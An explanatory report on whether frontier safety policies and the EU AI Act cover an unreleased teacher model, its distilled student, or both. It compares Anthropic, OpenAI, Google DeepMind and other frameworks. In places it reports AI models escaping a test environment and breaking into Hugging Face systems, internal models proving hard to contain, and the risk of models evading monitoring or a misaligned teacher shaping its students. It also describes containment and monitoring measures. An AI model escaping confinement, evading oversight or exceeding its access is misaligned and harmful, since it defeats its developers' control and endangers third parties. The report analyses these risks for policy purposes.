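# Should frontier safety policies evaluate the unreleased teacher model or the released student model?

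## Distillation and frontier safety policies

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies use it mainly to make small, cheap models that keep much of the ability of large, expensive ones. A company can then sell the student without releasing the teacher.

Many of the same companies have published frontier safety policies, which are their own rules for testing their most capable models for severe dangers, such as help with building a biological weapon. The policies also cover adding protections when a model does too well on the tests. The rules are about what "a model" can do, but distillation involves at least two models, which can get different test results.

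Suppose a company trains a large model, T, and keeps it in-house. It uses T to train a smaller model, S, which it sells. Its policy requires stronger protections once a model scores 50 points on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. T scores 70 and S scores 40. Has the company crossed its threshold?

One can argue that the company has not crossed the threshold of 50, because the public can use only S, which scores 40. One can also argue that it clearly has, because its servers now hold a model that scores 70, which employees may use every day and a thief might copy. S also learned from that model and may be more capable than its score suggests. The threshold doesn't settle the question because it limits ability without specifying which model the limit applies to.

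### How distillation works

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In ordinary training the developer feeds the model existing text and adjusts it to put more probability on the token that really comes next. Classical distillation, which Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace to work by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 2015, adds another target: the teacher's whole list of probabilities. A standard way to write the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

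L = (1 − λ) · [−ln p(y)] + λ · τ² · Σ q′(a) · ln [q′(a) / p′(a)]

In this formula, p is the student's probabilities, q is the teacher's, and y is the actual next token. The left-hand term is the ordinary training loss. The sum on the right, over every token a in the vocabulary, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when student and teacher agree exactly and grows as their probabilities differ more. Song and Zheng write this part as a cross-entropy, which differs from the divergence only by an amount the student cannot change. The mixing weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts relative to the real text.

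The primes mark probabilities softened by a temperature, τ. Softening raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a higher temperature makes them more even, so the teacher's relative probabilities for unlikely tokens have more effect on training. This also weakens the training signal, and the factor τ² compensates.

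A three-word vocabulary is enough to see the effect. The text so far is "The cat sat on the", and the real next word is "mat".

| | mat | sofa | moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Student | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Teacher, softened (τ = 2) | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Student, softened (τ = 2) | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The ordinary term is −ln 0.50, or 0.69. The divergence between the two softened rows is 0.12, or 0.48 after multiplying by τ² = 4. With λ = 0.5, the loss is the average of the two, about 0.59. Training on the real text alone would lower the student's probabilities for both "sofa" and "moon", since neither is "mat". The teacher's list also indicates that "sofa" is a decent guess and "moon" a poor one, so the combined loss slightly raises the probability of "sofa", even though the sentence never mentions one, and sharply lowers that of "moon".

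Matching probabilities requires access to the teacher's internals. In a simpler method, the teacher generates answers and the developer trains the student on them as ordinary text. Song and Zheng recount that the Chinese company DeepSeek made strong small models this way, using only the written solutions of its reasoning model R1. Because this method needs only text, an outsider who rents access to a model can attempt it too.

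Fixed answers from the teacher don't show the student how to continue after it takes a wrong step in a mathematical solution. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student generate its own attempt and training it on the teacher's probabilities at each point along the way. The developer can use much the same loss, but applies it to text the student wrote. For an 8-billion-parameter model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, Song and Zheng cite 1,800 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips used to train AI) for this method, against 17,920 for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The distilled model also did better on a mathematics competition test. But the 1,800 hours don't include building the stronger teacher, so the tenfold saving applies only to a company that already has one, which gives companies a good reason to have one.

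A developer can also train the teacher and student in the same period, which is called codistillation. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes an example. The released model, Maverick, learned from a much larger one, Behemoth, during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Meta used a loss that shifted the balance between the teacher's probabilities and the real text as training went on, in effect varying λ. Behemoth was still in training when Maverick was released. This complicates testing the teacher, because the version that taught Maverick and the fully trained version may not have the same abilities.

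As of 2026, training on generated text and on-policy distillation are both common, often one after the other, as in the recipe for Qwen3's smaller models, which starts with a supervised stage and then trains the student on its own attempts. Probability matching is now used largely within on-policy distillation. DeepSeek-V4, for example, learned on-policy from the full probability lists of more than ten specialist models. Codistillation at Llama 4's scale seems less common. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* says that modern AI development in general relies heavily on distillation and model-generated training data. The models named here all come from companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so they are a better guide to practice at those companies than at companies that keep weights private. DeepSeek-V4 also shows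 that a single teacher T and a single student S can be a simplification. A real student may have a dozen teachers, each strong in one field, and only one of them may have the dangerous ability.

### What a frontier safety policy does

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. By the end of 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares their components.

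A typical policy starts from a threat model, meaning a plausible path from an AI model to a catastrophe. The most common are help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that path becomes a serious worry. For instance, one threshold in the Anthropic policy that METR examined was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. Nine of the twelve policies had thresholds. Most thresholds are descriptions, and only a few policies rely heavily on numerical scores, so the 50 points in the example of T and S are a simplification. A developer must judge whether test results show that a model has the ability described.

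The next step is to test the model. A model that refuses a question, or fails it because it lacks the right tools, may still have the ability the question is meant to detect. Developers therefore try to bring out everything a model can do by training it further or giving it tools, which is called elicitation. METR found commitments to elicitation in seven policies. It matters a good deal for S, because its 40 points show little about its abilities if the testers did not try hard to bring them out.

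When a model reaches a threshold, the developer must apply safeguards, which are of two kinds. Deployment safeguards, which all twelve policies included, limit what users or the model itself can do while the model is in use. Examples are refusal training, input and output filters, and monitoring. Security safeguards, which eleven policies included, stop people from stealing or altering the weights. Filters don't stop someone who has stolen the weights, because the thief can run the model without them, and securing the weights doesn't stop a customer from asking the deployed model for dangerous instructions.

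Applying this distinction to T and S makes the opening question less contentious. T's 70 points are a reason to guard its weights even if T is never released to customers. S's 40 points help determine how strictly the company must filter customers' requests to S. A single yes-or-no answer on whether the company has crossed the threshold would needlessly tie these two decisions together. T also needs deployment safeguards if the company's own staff or automated systems use it, which is known as internal deployment. Deployment therefore covers more than release, and a policy written only with customers in mind will not cover T's internal use.

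Most policies also include conditions for halting deployment (nine policies) or for halting development if dangerous abilities appear before adequate protections do (eight policies). A halt to development can apply to a model that is never released, but a halt to deployment applies to such a model only if "deployment" includes internal use.

### Why a teacher stays in-house

Cost is one reason to release the student instead of the teacher, since a good model can be too expensive to sell. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, lists the benefits of distilling one's own models: cheaper operation, faster answers, and models small enough to run on a user's device. In the Llama 4 family, Behemoth has 288 billion active parameters (the internal values used to process any one token) and Maverick has 17 billion, so each token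 from Behemoth takes very roughly seventeen times the computation. Scout, the smallest model, fits on a single high-end GPU in compressed form. Behemoth has nearly two trillion parameters in total and would need about a dozen of those GPUs at the same compression.

A teacher may also be unfinished, as Behemoth was. Meta announced it on April 5, 2025 as a teacher for Scout and Maverick, credited it with making them the company's best models yet, and said it was holding Behemoth back because it was still training. Fortune's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Meta postponed the launch to June and then to "fall or later", and that senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team for a lack of progress. In July, Analytics India Magazine reported that a release was unlikely anytime soon, and Meta seems never to have released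 the model. Its next model, Muse Spark, came about a year after Llama 4 and was closed, according to *Life After Llama*. Lockwood's *Llama 4*, a page of personal notes, says Meta aborted Behemoth because it performed poorly. That may well be right, but Meta appears never to have announced that it had abandoned the model.

Behemoth is still the clearest public case of an unreleased teacher with released students, because Meta itself described it that way. Anyone could download the students, Scout and Maverick, but outside testers could not access Behemoth. The case gives little reason for alarm, since by all accounts Behemoth's problem was disappointing quality. Meta's announcement reports its standing on mathematics and science tests but gives no dangerous-capability score for it or for either student.

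Commercial secrecy is another motive for holding back a teacher, because rivals can use the answers of a model sold to the public to train their own. If a company sells access only to S, rivals can train only on S's answers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, first seen in early July, to extract the hidden reasoning of the company's models. A month later, The Information's *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs* reported that Chinese developers were seeking to extract the abilities of GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's strongest released model. Both cases concern released models, so they show why a company might hold back a teacher but do not prove that any company has done so for this reason.

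*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, 2026, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the two companies' internal debates. The sources said that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released, that these models have been hard or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought training should stop. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. The most important point for model T came from an Anthropic spokesperson, who said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

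Anthropic's own measurements are better evidence of the gap in ability than anonymous sources, who can exaggerate. Its chief science officer published them on December 4, including some for unreleased models, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The scores appear in an article in the Chinese technology press, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). On an in-house index that combines many tests, an internal model from November scores 186.3, while Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released, scores 179.4. That 6.9-point gap is larger than the 4.7-point gap between two successive releases, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Kaplan also confirmed that the November model is the strongest one in use inside the company. An internal model's lead can be brief, though. Fable 5.2 has since overtaken an internal model from August, which scores 175.8. The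 August model was ahead when it was new. That month Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that outperformed its best public model of the time (Gizchina, *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5*, 2026).

This evidence does not establish whether the frontier companies have many unreleased teacher models. A strong unreleased model might be teaching a smaller one, but it might also be a research tool, a product awaiting safety work, or an experiment that will go no further. Outsiders can't tell which from its score or from the fact that it is secret. A commenter on the forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* reasoned about what would follow if Anthropic had distilled its Opus 4.7 model from the stronger Mythos, but the argument depends entirely on that assumption. Meta named Behemoth as a teacher on the day it released the students. Anthropic and OpenAI have made no comparable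 public statement about their internal models, so someone who wanted to judge Fable 5.2 by its teacher's abilities would first have to ask Anthropic whether it had a teacher.

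## Which model each company's policy covers

A covered model is one to which a policy's testing and safeguard duties apply. Companies seldom define the term outright, so readers usually have to infer coverage from the event that triggers those duties. For the teacher and student models, the relevant events are creation, use inside the company, and release to outsiders.

A rule that applies once a model exists covers the teacher from the end of its training, or sooner if the company picks an earlier point. A rule that applies once a model is used internally covers the teacher when employees start writing code with it, though generating training data for the student may or may not count as use. A rule that applies only on release never covers the teacher. Companies mix these triggers and often choose a different one for each danger. METR lists testing during training, before deployment and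 after deployment among the schedules companies commit to.

Policies also differ in whether they apply to a model or to a deployment, meaning a particular way of making a model available. For example, Anthropic's strongest public products, Fable and Mythos, are the same underlying model, according to the company's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has different safeguards, and organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use it. Anthropic can measure the underlying model's abilities once for both products, but it has to judge each product's safeguards separately because Mythos may allow a request that Fable blocks.

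Unlike Fable and Mythos, T and S do not share weights. A thief who copied Fable's weights would also have Mythos's, but a thief who copied S would have only the 40-point model. A company could reasonably treat Fable and Mythos as two versions of one product, but if it treated T and S that way, it would be assuming something it has not measured.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026, and appears to be the latest. Its main requirement is that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the dangers Anthropic's models pose, the evidence from testing, and the protections in place. It must also explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

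Section 3.1 requires a report to cover every publicly deployed model. It requires coverage of an internally deployed model only if Anthropic has determined that the model "could pose risks related to high-stakes misalignment or automated R&D" and that those risks significantly exceed the risks of models in an earlier report. High-stakes misalignment means that an AI system with wide access to sensitive assets might carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Automated R&D means AI that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that is already dramatically accelerating AI progress. Any internal model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically.

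Anthropic does not have to include T in a Risk Report if T has no unusual ability in sabotage or AI research, however extensive its knowledge of pathogens. The omission looks deliberate, because a related rule also treats internal models differently from released ones. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analyzed in public, and the risks listed for released models include chemical and biological weapons. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analyzed models, but the list for internal models contains only misalignment and automated R&D.

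The difference makes sense because a model's biological knowledge does harm only if someone misuses it, and an internal model has few users, all of whom the company knows. A model can sabotage its developer's work without a malicious user, and it is most dangerous inside the company. Anthropic made a similar argument in May 2025, when it stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders. The biological threat it was concerned about involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards) than from theft.

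That argument is weaker for a more capable T. Version 3.4 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon. The second covers models that a well-resourced team could use in place of scarce, world-leading specialists to develop a new kind. A single such team with a stolen copy of T would be enough to create the second risk, so having few authorized users offers little protection.

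The policy could still protect T. Its table of thresholds refers to "AI systems" with a given ability and makes no exception for unreleased ones. For systems that can help people who have basic training, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include filters on requests and answers, access controls and measures to secure the weights. It also recommends that any frontier developer make a strong argument that neither use of its products nor theft of its weights will make catastrophic harm by small groups significantly more likely.

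But these passages bind Anthropic less than they seem to. The company describes the column of planned protections as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, and writes that it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The policy requires Anthropic to document a model's protections only if a Risk Report must cover that model. Anthropic could therefore test T thoroughly for biological danger and guard it well without publishing anything about either. The policy allows Anthropic to add T to a report but doesn't require it to.

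It is also unclear whether T is "internally deployed", because the policy does not define the term. If T only writes training examples for S, it may produce an enormous amount of text without any employee relying on it for other work. Anthropic could call that deployment, since the model is running at scale for a business purpose, or a step in training S. The answer matters even for misalignment, because a misaligned teacher could use the training examples to influence its successors. The misalignment threshold depends on use as well as ability, because it applies to systems that a company relies on heavily and gives extensive access. The same weights could meet it when connected to the company's code but not when in storage.

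S is the simpler case because Anthropic sells it, so a Risk Report must cover it. The report must include capability tests, alignment tests (tests of whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and a description of the model's protections. Anthropic can analyze similar models together if it justifies the grouping. Releasing a modest model like S would not trigger a separate analysis, so S would have to wait for the next regular report. A report can describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, and the next may come six months later, so a model released just after one cutoff could wait about seven months. Until then, readers would have to rely on the system card, a safety document that Anthropic publishes with a new release.

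Anthropic's policy does not require it to mention the teacher model when it reports on the student. The word "distillation" appears only in the changelog, in a note about attacks on stored models. So the policy has no rule for a released model that learned from a more dangerous one.

Earlier versions treated T differently. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that, under the original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. From version 2.0, in October 2024, it had to carry out a comprehensive assessment whenever "effective compute" grew fourfold or six months of improvements after initial training had accumulated. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for gains in algorithmic efficiency. Version 2.2, in May 2025, changed only the rule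 on insiders. Neither condition for assessment depended on release, so Anthropic would have had to assess a very large T even if it stayed unreleased, including against the weapons thresholds.

The old rule was less suited to S. A student can contain a great deal of knowledge even if training it took little computation, so its own computation may fall far short of a fourfold increase, and the changelog does not explain whether the teacher's computation counts. Version 2 also had fairly loose requirements for internal use. General release at the ASL-3 level required Anthropic to pass intensive red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards, while internal use required access controls and monitoring.

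Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, in version 3.0. Its stated reason was that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That is a reason to avoid unconditional promises to stop, but it does not obviously explain why a company should have to find out or disclose less about the biological abilities of a model it has already built. Just before the rewrite, according to Anthropic (2026), the company was still keeping a promise to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That promise concerned sabotage, not weapons, but as worded it depended only on a model's capability.

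### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) tracks biological and chemical ability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds in each. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical when it opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The 50 points in the example correspond to High, which in biology means meaningfully helping a novice create a known threat.

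Section 3.2 covers "any new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report does not address. (A Safeguards Report is OpenAI's internal account of how it will keep a dangerous model from causing severe harm.) The basic unit is therefore a deployment. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model it plans to deploy externally;
- any agentic system, including a significant agent used only internally, that substantially advances the capability frontier (an agentic system is one that takes actions as well as answering questions);
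- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights;
- an incremental update or a distilled model with an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability.

Being a teacher does not put T on the list. If T works as a powerful agent inside the company, the second example covers it. If it only produces text for S to learn from, that example probably doesn't. OpenAI could also include T on the basis of a forecast. When its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before external deployment, OpenAI will choose a checkpoint (a saved version of the model partway through training) and apply the framework to that. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, decides ambiguous cases. No fixed score or size automatically brings T under the framework.

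If OpenAI does test T and finds High biological ability, the consequences are fairly clear. It must bring security for the model up to its High standard. It must have equally strong safeguards against misuse only before *external* deployment, so keeping T in-house postpones them indefinitely. The requirements vary by danger:

| Ability at High | Security for the model | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
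|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Required | Before external deployment | Not in the category's guidelines |
| Cybersecurity | Required | For external deployment | For large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | Required | Not in the category's guidelines | Not in the category's guidelines |

For OpenAI, internal use matters most for hacking. It reasons that a model able to act on its own for long periods might get around the systems that confine and monitor it, which would weaken the company's defenses against every other risk.

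If a model reaches Critical in any of the three categories, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. The same caution applies to a model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical. A teacher model at that level therefore gets the strictest treatment in the framework even if it is never released.

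OpenAI covers student models in a footnote to section 3.2. Models that it distills, fine-tunes (trains further) or quantizes (stores the weights less precisely) from a model "previously determined not to cross a High capability threshold" will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has significantly increased. The threshold condition applies to the teacher's result, so if T had scored 45, OpenAI could ordinarily have released S without further measures. T scored 70, so the exemption does not apply.

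OpenAI can also rely on the footnote only if someone has tested the teacher and determined that it falls below High. This gives the company a practical reason to test a teacher early when it expects a low score. This incentive disappears when it expects a high score, because the footnote doesn't cover students of teachers that reach High.

OpenAI's framework has no specific rule for those students, so the general rule applies. S needs testing if it is a frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, or if it has a plausible chance of reaching High. OpenAI could dispute whether a small, cheap model is "frontier", but it would struggle to deny that S has a plausible chance of reaching High, given that S learned from a model 20 points over the threshold. On the most natural reading, the framework covers S, but this is an inference from the general wording.

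The list's wording about distilled models is also awkward. It covers a distilled model if its capability increases unexpectedly, but OpenAI doesn't specify what the increase is measured against. A score of 40 is a drop compared with T, but a large jump compared with the last small model OpenAI sold, which might have scored 15. OpenAI also cannot know that a jump has occurred without testing S at least lightly.

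Once S is covered, OpenAI runs automated tests on it. OpenAI tries to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model by using a version that almost never refuses, the strongest settings and the best available tools. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's real ability. The Safety Advisory Group can accept that S is below High, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies or expert testing. If the group accepts the score of 40, the framework requires no special biological safeguards for S, even though T scored 70.

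### OpenAI's rules after the framework

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets its legal duties. It sets a much lower threshold for harm, covering the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It defines the relevant risks as those arising from the development, storage, use or deployment of OpenAI's most advanced models, so the danger of keeping T on a server counts.

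The actual assessments are narrower in scope. OpenAI assesses covered models it has deployed externally and "in some cases internally". It does not specify which internal cases, and it assesses those only for risks from circumventing oversight. That wording excludes T's biological ability, much as Anthropic's reporting rule does. Once S is sold, OpenAI assesses it for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risk, cyberattacks, and loss of control, if the relevant laws cover that kind of model. OpenAI describes its approach to a fourth risk, harmful manipulation, as exploratory.

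The security chapter does apply to the teacher model. OpenAI lists encryption, continuous monitoring and access controls for unreleased model weights, which only authorized personnel may access. Both frameworks thus cover protecting a teacher from theft, but they differ on when the company must measure how dangerous the teacher is.

In August 2026, OpenAI conceded in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its 2025 rules were no longer enough. Its models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment. It also said it had already made monitoring mandatory in all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol model. Because this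 rule depends on a model's capability and activity, it could apply to T even if T never leaves the research environment.

OpenAI proposed an even earlier trigger on September 28. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing *any* frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would cover T while it was still learning. It might not cover S, because distillation can replace much of a student's reinforcement learning, so a developer could produce S without the kind of run OpenAI describes. OpenAI presented these as early guidelines and was still working on a framework to codify them.

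On November 18, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The most detailed account is *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection, monitors everything they generate, and can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order. Internal deployment begins when employees take the model out of the isolated environment and use it for real work. The model may then have access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, which OpenAI regards as a major change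 in risk. Before this step, the company tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it. One test replays records of past work by Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the new model would behave.

OpenAI also applies the same filters against cyberattacks and help with biological weapons during internal deployment as it does for the public. The 2025 framework required safeguards against misuse for a model with High biological ability only before external deployment. If OpenAI's employees are the only users of T, they now face roughly the same filters as customers would. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) also reports that OpenAI monitors all internal uses involving tools.

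These reviews cover an unreleased model much better than a release trigger does, but they may miss one used only as a teacher. Such a T could stay in the research stage permanently, generating examples inside the isolated environment. It would be contained and monitored, but it would never reach the review before internal deployment. S would go through the later stages and more extensive tests before release. OpenAI also publishes a system card for its most advanced models and brings in outside testers for the most capable. The published account does not specify whether reviewers of S must look at T's results.

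As of early December 2026, OpenAI appears not to have published its promised rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, so the thresholds still come from an April 2025 document. In that document, OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. OpenAI designated its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* on September 1, 2026. Its rules for T are now spread over several documents, and the newer ones are stricter about internal models but less exact about thresholds.

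### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 in April 2026. It uses "critical capability levels", which work like the thresholds in other policies, and sets a model's first external deployment as the fixed deadline for assessing it. A teacher that is never released never reaches that deadline. The company can still test the teacher, and has long used early-warning tests meant to show when a model is approaching a critical level.

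Google DeepMind's safeguards also differ by danger. It requires protections against misuse only for release, but its security requirements apply to the weights whether or not the model is released. This makes sense for a model the company has already tested. With an untested T, however, the company needs to know T's capability level to choose the right security, and its deadline for testing T is tied to a release that will not happen. In September 2025, Google DeepMind partly addressed internal use by extending its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its critical levels for AI research. As at Anthropic, the added attention goes to research ability and not to biology.

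The framework is unusual in giving a role to a model's provenance, meaning what the model came from, which can naturally be read to include its teacher. Assessors of S could then treat T's 70 points as a reason to examine S more closely, or treat a harmless teacher's results as a reason to examine its student less. OpenAI's footnote explicitly allows only the second use.

### Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI

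In its original *Frontier AI Framework*, of February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any model in its critical category. It also promised not to release any model in its high category and to limit access to such a model to a core research team. Meta could therefore keep a high-category T in-house as a teacher without breaking the ban on release, and it could release S with suitable protections if S fell into the lower, moderate category. The access limit would still prevent Meta from giving T to its whole staff. These rules applied when Meta announced Behemoth, but it has since issued a second version of the framework.

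Amazon's February 2025 policy focuses on deployment. The company committed not to deploy a model that exceeds its critical thresholds without appropriate safeguards. Microsoft's policy, from the same month, starts with screening tests of its most capable models, some of them during training, and follows up with deeper assessment where the results are worrying. Microsoft's approach is more likely to cover the teacher model, because a model can be among a company's most capable without being released.

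xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 sets some of its limits on the behavior of the finished system. One criterion is that the system answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries. That is a useful test of S with its safeguards switched on. It reveals little about T, or about what either model could do for someone who had removed its safeguards.

### Models T and S under the main policies

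The table uses the scores from the example and covers the case where employees use T for ordinary work as well as for teaching S. "Not stated" means that the company's published rules don't address the point.

| Policy | Model | Does the company have to test it? | For which risks? | What follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy 3.4 | T | Only if Anthropic determines that its risks greatly exceed earlier models' | Misalignment and automated research; a duty to report on biology is not stated | Planned ASL-3 protections; no public report on its biological ability |
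| | S | Yes | Weapons, misalignment and automated research | Included in the next Risk Report; no added biological safeguards at 40 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | T | If it is a major advance as an agent, or if OpenAI selects a checkpoint | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, self-improvement | High-standard security; misuse safeguards only before release |
| | S | Probably, under the general rule; a rule for students of dangerous teachers is not stated | The same three | No added biological safeguards at 40 |
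| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | T | In some cases | Circumventing oversight | Protection for unreleased weights; consequences of biological ability not stated |
| | S | Yes, if the relevant laws cover it | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Release if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| OpenAI, stage reviews of November 2026 | T | Yes, before employees use it outside isolation | Alignment and ease of monitoring; a biological threshold is not stated | Monitoring, and the same biological and cyber filters as for the public |
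| | S | Yes, before internal use and again before release | More extensive safety and alignment tests | Filters and monitoring; use of T's results not stated |
| Google DeepMind, framework 3.1 | T | Not by the pre-release deadline | Research ability, for large-scale internal use | Security for the weights according to capability level |
| | S | Yes, before first external deployment | The framework's critical capability levels | No added misuse safeguards at 40; provenance may count |

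The rows for S are similar. Every company has to examine the model it sells, and every company could conclude that a score of 40 requires no special biological safeguards, provided the testers tried hard enough to bring out what S can do. The rows for T vary much more, and small changes to the example alter them.

Suppose T's 70 points were for hacking. OpenAI would then have to add safeguards against misalignment before using T widely inside the company. Anthropic's policy has no separate cybersecurity threshold, so T's hacking skill would matter under that policy only if it made sabotage or automated research more dangerous. But a company's practice can be stricter than its policy, and Anthropic does protect Fable 5.2 against misuse in cybersecurity.

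If Anthropic used T for large-scale, fully autonomous research, T would automatically be in scope for the next Risk Report, which would have to document capability tests and protections for it. Readers might then learn about T's biological ability, but only because Anthropic had used it for that research.

How the company releases S also matters. If OpenAI published S's weights instead of selling access, it would have to treat that as a significant change in deployment. It would also normally fine-tune S during testing, since anyone who downloaded the weights could do the same. A model that scored 40 behind OpenAI's own interface might score higher after fine-tuning, and could cross the threshold without learning anything more from T.

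## Which model the law covers

Most laws on frontier AI identify a model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, and then impose duties based on what the company does with it. A developer can estimate compute before training starts and without running any tests. This measure works less well for distilled models, because some of the student's ability comes from computation that went into the teacher.

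Suppose the company trained the teacher model, T, with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, then used 10²⁴ to generate training examples with T and 10²⁵ to train the student model, S, on them. Which of the two models a law covers depends on its compute threshold, which of these three numbers it adds together, and whether it imposes duties for a model that nobody outside the company can use.

### The European Union's market test

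The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the law presumes that a model is in this class if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. T's training compute is twenty times the threshold. But the duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, which ordinarily means supplying it to someone there, and the company never supplies T to anyone.

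Some internal use also counts as placing a model on the market, according to a Commission list reproduced by the law firm Freshfields. Besides models offered through an app or a cloud service, the list includes models run in processes "essential for providing a product or service" to outsiders, or in processes that affect people's rights in the EU. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* also cites recital 97 of the Act's preamble, which says that if a company builds its own model into an AI system and sells the system, the model is treated as placed on the market too. A product that quietly passed hard questions from S to T would therefore bring T under the Act.

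A T used only to teach S is harder to classify. S would not exist without T, so T looks essential to providing a product. But the teaching ends before anyone buys S, and the company could then delete T without customers noticing. The phrase "essential for providing" fits the second argument slightly better, and none of the listed examples involves a teacher.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. This exemption is now in dispute. In October 2026 The Next Web reported, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argued that the exemption puts such testing beyond the law's reach. On their reading, T might be exempt forever, because it never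 reaches the market. One can reply that "before" refers to a stage on the way to market, and a permanent in-house model is not on its way there. This reply is fairly strong if T writes the company's software every day, but weaker if T only generates training data, because that is development in the ordinary sense.

The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, and it can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The guidelines don't bind companies, though, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

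### How the EU counts a student's compute

S is for sale, so it meets the market test. But the company trained it with exactly 10²⁵ operations, and the presumption applies only above that number.

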